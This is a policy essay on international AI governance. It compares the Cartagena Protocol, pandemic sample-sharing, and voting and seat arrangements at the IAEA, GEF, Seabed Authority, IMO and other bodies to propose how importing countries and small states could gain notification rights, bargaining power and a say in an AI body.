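The word "voluntary" in the UN's mandate is a bad sign, given the IAEA's experience. A safety regime that gave poor countries fixed duties but relied on donations to help them would repeat an arrangement that developing countries have complained about for decades. Frontier states should pay for the basic work, such as testers' salaries and incident contact points, through compulsory contributions on a fixed scale, as IAEA members pay for inspections. Donors could add money for larger projects. If the compulsory payments fall short, countries should be able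 to postpone the duties that depend on them, which the WTO's customs agreement allows but the Montreal Protocol does not.

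## The right to be informed, to refuse and to bargain

A country that buys its technology abroad needs to know what it will receive and be able to refuse it. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted under the Convention on Biological Diversity in January 2000, gave importers of genetically modified crops the right to do both. In 2007 Indonesia tried a blunter method, withholding virus samples that vaccine makers needed. Countries that import AI could copy both approaches, but software is harder to stop at a border than seed, and it is also harder to withhold than a virus.

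### Notice before the first shipment

The Protocol covers *living modified organisms*, which are living things with new combinations of genes produced by biotechnology. The full procedure applies before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting.

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to sell modified maize seed in Zambia. Brazil must notify Zambia's biosafety authority in writing, or require the company to do so. The notice describes the genetic change and the intended use, and includes an existing risk assessment. It also gives the seed's legal status in Brazil, with the reasons for any ban, and the results of any notices sent to other countries.

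Zambia has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receiving it to decide. It can approve the import, attach conditions, prohibit it, extend the deadline or ask for more information, which pauses the deadline. It must give reasons for anything except unconditional approval. If Zambia misses the deadline, its silence does not count as consent, so a backlog at a small office cannot let a product in by default.

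The decision must rest on a scientifically sound risk assessment, but Zambia can require the exporter to carry it out and pay for it. Because exporters have an interest in a favorable result, the Protocol obliges the exporting country to require accuracy by law, and companies cannot keep the summary of the assessment secret.

Zambia may refuse the seed even if scientists do not know how much harm it would do. It may also weigh social and economic effects, but only those that arise from the seed's impact on biodiversity, especially on the value of biodiversity to indigenous and local communities. A fear that local seed merchants would lose business would probably not qualify.

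Members post their laws, risk assessment summaries and final decisions in a shared database, the Biosafety Clearing-House. This lets a country with few specialists see how a country with many assessed the same seed.

### Who wanted the rules and who stayed out

Most developing countries negotiated together as the Like-Minded Group. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000), the main opposition came from the Miami Group: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. A first attempt to finish the treaty failed in Cartagena in 1999. In *United States*, a chapter on the American position, Enright describes some of the proposed duties as impossible to carry out or needlessly expensive. Enright also writes that most developing countries had no experience with modern biotechnology and feared that irresponsible exporters would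 take advantage of them.

Much of the dispute was about grain for eating and processing. A treaty that covered seeds but not these commodities would have left out 90% of the trade in modified organisms, according to the campaign group GRAIN's *Sprouting up trade rush supersedes biosafety*. The compromise gave commodities a lighter procedure. A government that approves a modified crop for its own market must post the decision in the database within 15 days, and importing countries then decide under their own laws. The shipping documents need only state that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms.

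The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia never joined the Protocol. Members can apply their own import laws to American maize, but the United States does not have to notify them under the Protocol. The absence of these exporters has also made it riskier to refuse imports. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against the European Union's delays in approving modified crops, in a case brought by the United States, Canada and Argentina. The panel declined to take the Protocol into account because those three countries were not bound by it. An AI agreement without the United States would have the same weakness.

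### How often countries use the procedure

About 90 members answered the relevant questions for the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review* (2020). Only 19 had received a notice about an organism for release during the reporting period, 15 had made a decision, and two reported a prohibition. Companies sell few modified crops and some of the largest exporters are outside the treaty, so these low numbers do not prove that the procedure failed.

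Poorer countries use their right to decide on imports of genetically modified organisms. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Review of consistency of information* (2024) checked reports from 145 members and found that 21 had approved such imports for release. Eighteen of these were developing countries, ten of them in Africa. Kenya had approved trials of insect-resistant maize and cotton, and Mali had imported modified mosquitoes.

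Eighteen of the 21, however, had published no such decision in the database, although some had filed theirs under another heading. Three members said they had prohibited an import, but none had posted the prohibition, so other countries could not learn from the refusals.

Reporting of accidents was even worse. A member must notify the affected countries and the database as soon as it knows of a release likely to cause significant harm across a border. Fifteen members had become aware of modified organisms entering their territory by accident, yet the database held no such notices. This is partly because each country decides for itself whether an incident is likely to cause significant harm. One explained that its incidents, which involved petunias and aquarium fish, were unlikely to do so.

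Many members also lack the means to use their rights. In the 2020 review, no country in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean said its needs for training and institutions had been met. Indonesia reported that it imports unlabelled American and Argentine maize and soybeans because exporters mix genetically modified and ordinary crops to keep prices down. The importers treat the cargo as unmodified and never apply for a safety assessment.

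During a food shortage in 2002, before the Cartagena Protocol took effect, Zambia rejected American food aid that contained genetically modified maize. The treaty later gave countries like Zambia better information and a recognised procedure, but refusing would still hurt a country that needed the food.

### Indonesia's virus samples

By early 2007 more people had died of H5N1 bird flu in Indonesia than in any other country. Like other countries, Indonesia had been sending virus samples to laboratories that worked with the World Health Organization (WHO). The government stopped sending them after it learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might be unable to afford.

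This was dangerous, because scientists need fresh samples to track how a virus is changing and to update vaccines. It also led WHO's members to adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, after four years of negotiation. Countries are expected to share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that receive them from WHO's network sign contracts in return. A vaccine maker chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line, reserving a share at affordable prices, or licensing its technology. Companies that use the network also pay an annual contribution.

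The framework covers only influenza, and it did not settle what companies owe if they use only a virus's genetic sequence. Covid-19 exposed both gaps. Chinese scientists put the genome online in January 2020, which helped companies make vaccines quickly, but rich countries bought most of the early doses.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is meant to prevent a repeat. It sets a target of giving WHO 20% of pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments to distribute. But the terms for sharing pathogens and benefits are in an unfinished annex, and countries cannot begin to ratify the agreement until they agree on the annex.

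KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes the main dispute. Many developing countries want users of pathogen data to register and sign contracts before they get access. Wealthy countries reply that this would slow research when speed matters most. James Love, director of the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, proposes leaving the data open and requiring a contract when a company wants to sell the resulting product. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network objects that a company approached five years later "can just say no".

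Indonesia is still making its case, now speaking for a large alliance of developing countries. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports its answer to the European complaint that contracts are too transactional: "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to."

Negotiators missed their deadline in May 2026. They reported significant progress after a ninth round in November but did not agree on a final text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March 2027, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

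The United States, which has left WHO, is making separate deals that exchange health aid for samples and data. It had signed nearly three dozen by late April 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*. Each deal gives the United States another source of samples, which makes a joint refusal by the remaining countries less effective.

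### The same rights for AI

Notifying countries about a new AI model could be simpler than notifying them about a new seed, because one filing in a shared database would reach them all. The developer could file when it gives its home government early access, which under the American voluntary scheme can be up to 30 days before release. The notice would describe the model's main abilities, the tests it had been through and any government restrictions on it.

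Thirty days is much shorter than 270, but a nine-month review would be too slow for AI, because a developer that released a new version every three months would have released three more before the answer arrived. A developer can also replace a model on its own servers without shipping anything, so the duty to notify should apply to every major version change as well as to the first sale.

Developers would dislike revealing their plans to 190 governments, and nobody should circulate instructions for using a model to attack banks. The Protocol sensibly lets an exporter ask for commercial details to stay confidential, but requires the summary of the risk assessment to be available.

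A right to the evidence should include the power to make the developer pay for missing tests. But Zambia is a small market, and if a $40,000 test in Bemba would cost more than the developer expected to earn there, the company might not sell to Zambia. If ten countries with the same language or equipment asked for one test together, the cost would fall to $4,000 per market.

Refusal can work reasonably well for a model that runs on the developer's servers. The company can block accounts country by country, and Zambia can forbid its banks, hospitals and power companies from using the model. Some people would get round the block by disguising their location, but a power company could not easily do so in secret. AI inside other products is a bigger problem. Hospital software may send patients' records to a model the hospital has never heard of, much as modified soybeans reach Indonesia in unlabelled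 cargo. Sellers should have to name the model and version they use, since a regulator would learn almost nothing from a warning that software "may contain" AI.

None of this stops an open-weight model, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. Zambia could still keep the model out of its hospitals, but it could not stop criminals from using it. Zambia's only chance to influence the release is beforehand.

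Giving every country a veto would go too far. If each of 190 countries had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a release, the chance that none would object would be 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15%. Countries would then block most open models, including harmless ones that many poor countries want. A better rule would let any country submit evidence of a serious danger and require the developer's home regulator to answer in writing before the release. This right would be much weaker than Zambia's right over maize seed, and for the most dangerous models Zambia would depend on how strict the home regulator was.

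An AI agreement should specify more clearly than the Protocol does which incidents abroad must be reported. It could list events that always require a report, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission or a fault that injures a patient. Developers as well as governments should have to report, because a developer may see the same failure among customers in several countries. Reports would be most urgent for open models, because a warning may be all that a developer can offer people who run their own copies.

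### What an importing country could withhold

Indonesia had leverage because vaccine makers needed its samples, could not easily get equivalents elsewhere, and depended on the government to send them. Few things that developers want from importing countries meet all three conditions.

| What a country might withhold | Do AI developers need it? | Can they get it elsewhere? | Cost to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
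| Text already online | Yes | They already have copies | Low, but withholding achieves little |
| Unpublished records and recordings | For local products | Often not | Worse AI in local languages |
| Minerals | Yes, through chipmakers and data centre builders | Usually, at a higher price | Lost exports and jobs |
| Users | Yes, in large markets | Not if the market is very large | Lost access to the product |
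| Incident reports | Yes, for safety | Sometimes | More danger at home and abroad |

Data is the resource that developing countries mention most. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, calls for treating training data as a "sovereign resource" whose use those countries control and benefit from. This comes too late for text that companies have already copied. Unpublished health records and speech recordings are more promising, provided that the people they describe are protected. But even these may give a country limited bargaining power, because Zambians, for example, need AI that understands Bemba more than a developer needs Bemba recordings.

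A country could share such data on conditions. Researchers from Uganda and the DR Congo did this with Ebola sequences, letting anyone view them but restricting their use. Similar terms would be hard to enforce against an AI company because it is difficult to prove which data a model was trained on. Shashikant's objection applies here too, so the country should get the company's signature before handing over the data.

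Minerals give a few countries real bargaining power, but a boycott would be a poor way to use it against AI companies. The DR Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, and prices rose after it suspended exports in 2025. Most cobalt goes into batteries, however, so an embargo would hurt carmakers far more than AI companies. Data centres use large amounts of copper, but Zambia produces only about 4% of the world's supply and earns most of its export income from it, so it would run out of money long before developers faced a shortage. Mineral exporters would do better to ask for testing laboratories or computing time when they negotiate supply deals. Separate deals carry the same danger as the American health agreements, since each country that settles alone weakens the bargaining position of the rest.

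India, Brazil and Indonesia can use their numbers of users as leverage, because a developer would not want to lose those markets. Zambia would need to act with other African countries. Together they could refuse to buy a model for public services until its developer supplied the evidence, which is close to Love's proposal for medicines. This threat is easier to carry out than a general ban because governments control the purchases and citizens could keep using the model in the meantime.

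Incident reports are the nearest equivalent to virus samples, but withholding them usually gives a country less bargaining power. Suppose a fault appears in five countries and each has an independent 50% chance of reporting it. The developer then has a 97% chance of hearing about it, and still has a 94% chance if one country refuses to report. Zambia would have more bargaining power over a fault that appears only in Bemba, because the developer may never learn of it otherwise, but Zambians would also suffer most if it went unreported.

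Countries should give developers urgent warnings about faults freely and unconditionally. They can bargain over the more detailed material that developers want afterwards, such as system records, local test results and help reproducing the fault. A standard contract could promise the reporting country a prompt repair, the developer's findings and a share of any tools built from its data. Governments should agree on that contract before an emergency arises, while withholding information would put nobody in immediate danger.

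## Seats and votes that protect both the few and the many

Governments would have to agree on an AI regime's tests, deadlines, contracts and contributions, and keep revising them. Votes on these matters could put two groups at a disadvantage, and protecting one often exposes the other. Frontier states are few but would bear most of the duties, so the other members could pass rules whose burden falls almost entirely on four or five countries. Small states are numerous, but each is easy to outvote, and a powerful country can ignore or threaten it.

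### Twenty states and four voting rules

Suppose four states that host frontier developers and 16 that don't are voting on a rule requiring a new test for frontier models. If each state has one vote, the rule needs 11 votes to pass, so the 16 can impose it even if all four host states object.

Weighted votes can let a few frontier states outvote all the others. If the four frontier states split 90% of the votes equally, each has 22.5%, and any three of them can pass a rule alone. If a rule instead needs a majority in each group, three frontier states and nine of the 16 others must support it. Two frontier states can then block it, and so can eight of the others. Under consensus, any state can block it.

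| Voting rule | Who can pass a rule | Chance that a frontier state's vote is decisive | Chance that another state's vote is decisive | Chance that a proposal passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Any 11 states | 18% | 18% | 41% |
| Weighted votes | Three frontier states, or two with nine others | 38% | 7% | 46% |
| A majority in each group | Three frontier states with nine others | 15% | 6% | 13% |
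| Consensus | All 20 states | Almost zero | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The percentages assume that every state votes by tossing a coin. A vote is *decisive* if changing it would change the result, a measure of voting power that the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946. When each group needs its own majority, a frontier state is decisive only if exactly two of the other three frontier states vote yes (3/8 of the time) and at least nine of the 16 others do too (about 40% of the time):

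3/8 × 0.40 ≈ 15%.

One of the 16 is decisive if exactly eight of the other 15 vote yes (19.6%) and at least three of the four frontier states do (5/16):

0.196 × 5/16 ≈ 6%.

These figures assume that each government votes independently and at random, and bloc voting can change them completely. If the 16 non-frontier states always vote together under one state, one vote, a frontier state's chance of being decisive falls from 18% to zero. If a rule needs a majority in each group and two of the four frontier states oppose every binding rule, none passes and no other state's vote can change the outcome. If two frontier states instead always take opposite sides, a rule needs the votes of both the other frontier states, so either of them can block it alone.

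The measure also leaves out what states can do together. A small state is slightly more likely to cast a deciding vote under weighted votes (7%) than under separate majorities (6%), but with weighted votes the 16 together cannot block anything that three frontier states want. For a group that mainly fears having rules imposed on it, the power to block matters more than the chance of casting a deciding vote.

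Separate majorities make deadlock more likely. In the example, 13% of random proposals pass, compared with 41% under one state, one vote. Real proposals pass more often because governments negotiate before they vote, but a failed vote still favours those who prefer the existing rules. For example, if members cannot agree on a new test, developers keep using the old one.

Trager and colleagues point out that consensus tends in practice to give powerful states more influence, even though it lets any small state block a decision. The United States can hold out alone for years, whereas a small country that does so may face pressure from all the others.

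If votes are weighted, members also have to choose what to base the weights on. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If votes were weighted by computing power, the United States could pass any rule alone, and China's 15% would never affect the result. Weighting by population would favour India and China instead.

Countries where half the world's merchant tonnage is registered can block an amendment to the main treaty on pollution from ships by objecting after its adoption. Owners often register ships wherever the terms suit them, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have more than 40% of the tonnage as a result. If votes on AI rules depended on where data centres are, companies could similarly shift votes between countries by choosing where to build.

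### Reserved seats at the nuclear agency

The IAEA reserves seats for advanced countries on its 35-member Board of Governors but gives each Board member one vote. The outgoing Board designates the ten countries it judges most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced country in any region not represented among the ten. All the agency's member states elect the rest.

Developing countries disliked the idea from the start, as Mayhew recounts in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026). An American draft of 1955 proposed a Board of 16 members, only six of them elected. Israel complained that no major international organisation had "so tortuous a method" of choosing its governing body. India's delegate feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. A group of 12 countries eventually settled on 23 members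 from eight regions, close to a list India had suggested.

Egypt wanted countries that claimed to be superior in atomic energy to prove it. An AI body would need a similar test, because frontier states could keep newcomers out if they chose their own successors. The body might reserve seats for any country whose developers had trained a model above the treaty's threshold. Outsiders could check that more easily than a general claim to be advanced.

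Belgium argued that uranium producers should have seats by right because the agency could not exist without them. Most of Belgium's uranium came from the Congo, then its colony, so Congolese ore strengthened Belgium's claim to a seat. Members later abolished the separate seats for producers. The DR Congo could make a similar argument about its cobalt today, but AI depends on cobalt far less than nuclear power depends on uranium.

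The IAEA has found it easier to add an advanced country to its Board than to enlarge the elected part. A 1984 amendment, in force since 1990, made room for China. Another, adopted in 1999, would expand the Board to 43 members, but two-thirds of the agency's members must accept it, and it has still not taken effect. Some countries cannot stand for election because they belong to none of the regions on the agency's list. An AI treaty could avoid both problems by assigning every member to a region when it joins and adding an elected seat for, say, every ten new members.

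### Counting countries and money

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds environmental projects in developing countries, uses a double majority. If its Council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of participating countries, which is at least 112 of the 186, and of countries that gave 60% of the contributions. Neither the main donors nor the recipients can therefore direct the money without support from the other group.

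In the 20-state example, suppose the four frontier states each contribute 22.5% of the budget. Two of them and all 16 others would together provide only 55%, so a decision needs at least three frontier states. It also needs 12 countries in total, so three frontier states would have to win over nine others, and four would need eight. This is very close to requiring a majority in each group.

The result depends on equal contributions. If one frontier state paid 75%, it would meet the money condition on its own, and the other three would lose their protection. An AI body should therefore count frontier states by number, not by what they spend or own. The committee of the Montreal Protocol's fund already counts members this way in its two groups of countries.

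Most countries share a seat on the GEF Council. The Council has 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries, and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union (GEF, 2024). Each member represents a *constituency*, which can be a group of countries or a single country.

Sharing a seat takes few resources, but it can leave a small state with a representative it did not want. If a constituency cannot agree on a new representative, the old one stays, and if that person is unavailable, the seat stays empty. The Global Environment Facility's own evaluation office (GEF IEO) compared the facility with 17 other international organisations and found that it did relatively well on representation and transparency.

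### Chambers for the seabed

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, groups states by their interests. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, agreed in 1982, declared the minerals there the common heritage of mankind. It would have required mining companies to sell technology to developing countries, and it would have limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. The United States and several other industrial countries refused to join on these terms.

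An agreement in 1994 changed the rules to win them over. It removed the technology requirement and the production limits, and it gave industrial states more protection in the Authority's Council, which has 36 seats:

- four for large consumers or importers of the minerals;
- four for the countries that have invested most in seabed mining;
- four for major exporters of the same minerals;
- six for developing countries with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states;
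- eighteen shared out so that the whole Council represents the world's regions fairly.

Consumers, investors and exporters each form a *chamber*, and the developing countries in the Council's last two groups form a fourth. If the Council cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, a decision normally needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any chamber can block it. A proposal could win 33 votes to 3 and still fail if the three opponents were all investors.

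The agreement guaranteed a consumer's seat to the country with the world's largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States. It has never taken the seat because it has not ratified the convention, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law. Most other industrial states joined after 1994, so the concessions were not wasted, but developing countries gave up benefits they had negotiated and still failed to attract the country they most wanted. An AI treaty should make such concessions conditional on ratification and restore the original terms if a frontier state does not join within, say, five years.

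The power to block can also get a mining plan approved. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. Two of the four investors can therefore save a plan that the other 34 members oppose.

The same choice would matter for AI. If a safety body needed separate majorities to approve a dangerous model, two frontier states in the 20-state example could keep it off the market, but if the body needed separate majorities to stop the model, two frontier states could protect it. A model with a serious unresolved danger should probably stay unreleased by default until the body approves it. Applying that default to routine products would let any slow committee hold back useful technology.

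### A board for the International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization whose board would include frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society. They suggest reserving seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and changing the list as other countries catch up. They would also give the other states a voice to balance these reserved seats, but they do not specify the number of seats or the voting rule.

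The proposal allows some unfairness because powerful states may not join a body in which they have little influence. According to the proposal, AI may also be harder to govern than nuclear power. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge more. Some may see an inspection body as a chance to learn a rival's secrets. A reserved seat should therefore give a country a vote on standards but no right to see confidential information about another country's developers.

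The legal form of the organisation would affect who gets a vote. Trager and colleagues consider a UN agency, an independent non-profit and a public-private partnership. A UN agency would have the widest legitimacy but could be slow. ICANN, the private non-profit that manages internet domain names, is effective, but many governments resent their lack of influence over it.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is a useful model of a partnership. Its board has ten voting seats for donors, including companies and foundations, and ten for recipient governments, charities and communities affected by the diseases. If the board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of each group. This protects both donors and the people who receive treatment, some of whom cast their own votes instead of relying on their governments.

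An AI board could adapt this by giving eight seats to frontier states and their developers and eight to other states and the public, and requiring a majority in each group to approve a decision. Governments should hold most of the seats in both groups because they would have to enforce the rules. Companies should not be able to block a safety standard that every frontier government supports, so they might be allowed to discuss such standards but not vote on them.

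This board could still be too slow for an emergency. Its director might have the power to issue a warning immediately or to recommend suspending a model for 30 days, after which the board would have to confirm the decision. The 30-day limit would give frontier states some protection against a director who acted without good reason, and small states would learn of a danger even if the board were deadlocked.

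### The vote to postpone the shipping rules

Voting rules protect small states only if those states can safely vote as they wish. In April 2025 a committee of the IMO, the UN shipping agency, approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would charge ships whose emissions exceeded certain limits and use some of the money to help developing countries. The vote was 63 to 16 with 24 abstentions, some from Pacific island states that thought the plan too weak, according to e-mc2.gr's *Trump threatens vulnerable countries before key shipping emissions vote*.

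The committee was due to adopt the plan formally in October. In August, the American secretaries of state, commerce, energy and transportation rejected it in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). A week before the October vote, the US government publicly threatened the plan's supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and other penalties.

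Private threats went further, according to nine American, European and developing-country diplomats interviewed by Friedman, Bearak and Smialek for *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. American officials told an Asian ambassador that the country's sailors would not be able to leave their ships in American ports, and warned Caribbean diplomats that the United States might bar them from entering. Eight European envoys, officials and observers gave similar accounts in E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*. The US government acknowledged derailing the deal but strongly denied making personal threats or intimidating anyone.

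On 17 October Saudi Arabia called a vote to delay the decision on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework by a year, and won by 57 to 49. Another 21 countries abstained and eight did not attend, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. The motion needed 54 votes, so it would have failed if four of its supporters had voted against it. Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* reported that Pacific island representatives walked out in protest.

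Researchers at University College London concluded the American pressure appeared to have worked, because several countries had changed sides since April (India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*). Fear was only part of the reason for the result, since China and Russia supported the delay and an American official said some countries already had doubts about the plan. But four votes made the difference, so the threats would have had to sway only a few governments.

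Support recovered at the spring 2026 meeting, where 59 countries wanted to keep working from the framework and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. Five countries had returned to supporting the framework and ten more had moved from abstention to support, while only two had moved the other way. The supporters were still far from adopting it. Postponing the decision had needed only a simple majority, but amending the treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, which would be 74 if the same 110 countries voted.

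The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and approved an outline for a new text instead of voting on the framework. The new rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that members were looking for a compromise and that forcing a decision could make later work on guidelines, verification and certification harder, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026).

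The compromise would probably be worse for small island states. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that companies could invest in their own projects instead of paying into a fund, and might earn a return on them. One delegate thought the money would go to commercially attractive projects and reach small islands last. Tonga objected that the compromise merely delayed the main arguments. Tuvalu said it was ready to go to the International Court of Justice.

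Members will negotiate the new text in April 2027 and could adopt it that October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. Two years of seeking agreement have so far moved the proposal towards the positions of its strongest opponents. Consensus may still be worthwhile if it brings the United States and Saudi Arabia into rules that they will enforce, but much of the burden of compromise falls on the island states.

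A frontier state could put similar pressure on members of an AI body by threatening to withhold chips or models. The treaty could treat retaliation for a vote as a breach and let the injured country claim compensation. But retaliation would be hard to prove when the threat was private, and the rule would not bind a frontier state outside the treaty. Secret ballots would make it harder to punish a particular country for its vote, but they would hide that vote from its own citizens. They may be justified for decisions on a specific company's model, where the commercial stakes and the temptation to threaten are greatest.

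A motion to postpone a decision should need the same majorities as the decision itself, because a government under pressure may find it easier to vote for a delay than against the rule. In the 20-state example, any 11 states could postpone a rule by simple majority. If the motion needed a majority in each group, at least three frontier states and nine others would have to support it. The treaty could allow one postponement by simple majority, for governments that need more time, and require a majority in each group for any further postponement.

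### Who can afford to attend

Large delegations have an advantage before anyone votes, because much of the bargaining takes place in working groups. If five groups meet at the same time and Zambia sends two people, it misses three of them. A frontier state with 20 delegates can put four in each.

IMO chief Dominguez told members in November that growing delegations had strained the organization's headquarters and that it could not add seats without extending the building, according to PortNews' *IMO chief tells delegates to deliver global greenhouse gas measure* (2026). The GEF allows each Council member only two advisers in the meeting room, sends out papers at least four weeks before a regular meeting, and provides interpretation between English, French and Spanish. These rules help small delegations, though a large government can still employ 50 people at home to read the papers.

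Some poorer countries also need help paying for delegates to travel to meetings. The Seabed Authority relies on voluntary donations to help some delegates from developing countries attend, so their attendance depends on donors, who may have interests in the outcome. If an AI body paid for two delegates from each of 80 poorer countries to attend three meetings a year, at $5,000 per person per meeting, it would spend $2.4 million a year, which compulsory contributions could cover. Paying for a shared team of technical advisers might help even more, because a delegate who cannot judge a test for dangerous capabilities has to rely on the countries that wrote it.

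The body should also limit how many working groups meet at once. If no more than two met at the same time, Zambia's two delegates could cover every meeting. The meetings would take longer, but decisions would be less likely to surprise countries with small delegations.

### People whose governments do not speak for them

Many of a state's people may have no influence over how it votes. Their government might want to use AI to watch its critics, or it might ignore a language that few voters speak. It could help to give people outside government some say, provided that companies and well-funded campaigners do not take over that role.

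The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, gives equal voting power to three chambers of members, representing environmental, social and economic interests. If the economic chamber had 500 companies and the environmental chamber had 100 charities, one charity would have as much weight as five companies. The FSC also splits the votes in each chamber equally between richer and poorer countries, which keeps a large number of European members from outvoting everyone else.

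An AI standards body could have chambers for developers, for workers and users, and for safety and human rights groups. Balanced votes would not guarantee strict standards, however. Greenpeace International helped found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) but left in 2018, saying that its certificates did not protect forests consistently. A company could also fund a friendly users' group, making that chamber independent in name only. Members should have to disclose their funding, and each chamber should be able to reject applicants that depend on money from another chamber.

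Indigenous peoples have seats in some international bodies, but usually without much power. The GEF invites their representatives to attend Council meetings, where they may speak if the chair asks them to but cannot vote. This is still more than it offers governments that are not on the Council, whose representatives may only observe. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues has 16 members, half nominated by governments and half by indigenous organisations. Its advice to UN bodies is not binding.

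A seat on an AI board would be most useful to indigenous peoples when the board was making decisions about their languages, knowledge or land. A general right to speak might achieve little if the board spent most of its time on tests for cyberattacks. A consent requirement would protect a small group better than one vote among 20. The regime could require developers to get a community's consent before using recordings of its language in an official test, even if the national government had already agreed.

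Citizens' assemblies bring in people who belong to no organisation. Organisers choose members by lottery, give them evidence from experts, and ask them to discuss a question and then make recommendations. The Global Assembly of 2021 brought together 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change. It presented a declaration at that year's UN climate summit, but governments had no obligation to respond.

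Meta has run the closest equivalents on AI, with help from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In 2023 more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots. Majorities accepted chatbots that behaved like humans or used past conversations, provided users knew. A second forum in 2024 involved about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They preferred AI agents adapted to their region or culture over standard ones, and accepted agents that remembered earlier conversations if users had control.

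These results are useful evidence that people in different countries can discuss AI in detail and often agree on conditions for its use. They are weak evidence about whether the public would accept the risks of frontier models, because Meta set the subject and asked mainly about products. A public body would need to choose the questions, and the experts should include people who disagree with the developers.

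Random selection also does not protect small countries. If organisers drew 100 people in proportion to population, India would have about 18 members on average, the United States four, and Zambia 0.25, so most assemblies would include no Zambians. Organisers could reserve places for each region, but a single Zambian should not have to speak for the whole country. It would be better to hold local discussions in many countries and send the results to the global assembly.

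An assembly would have more influence if the board had to answer each recommendation in writing within six months and explain any refusal. The assembly could also have the right to put one proposal a year on the board's agenda. Governments would still decide, but they could not avoid an awkward question by never scheduling a vote.
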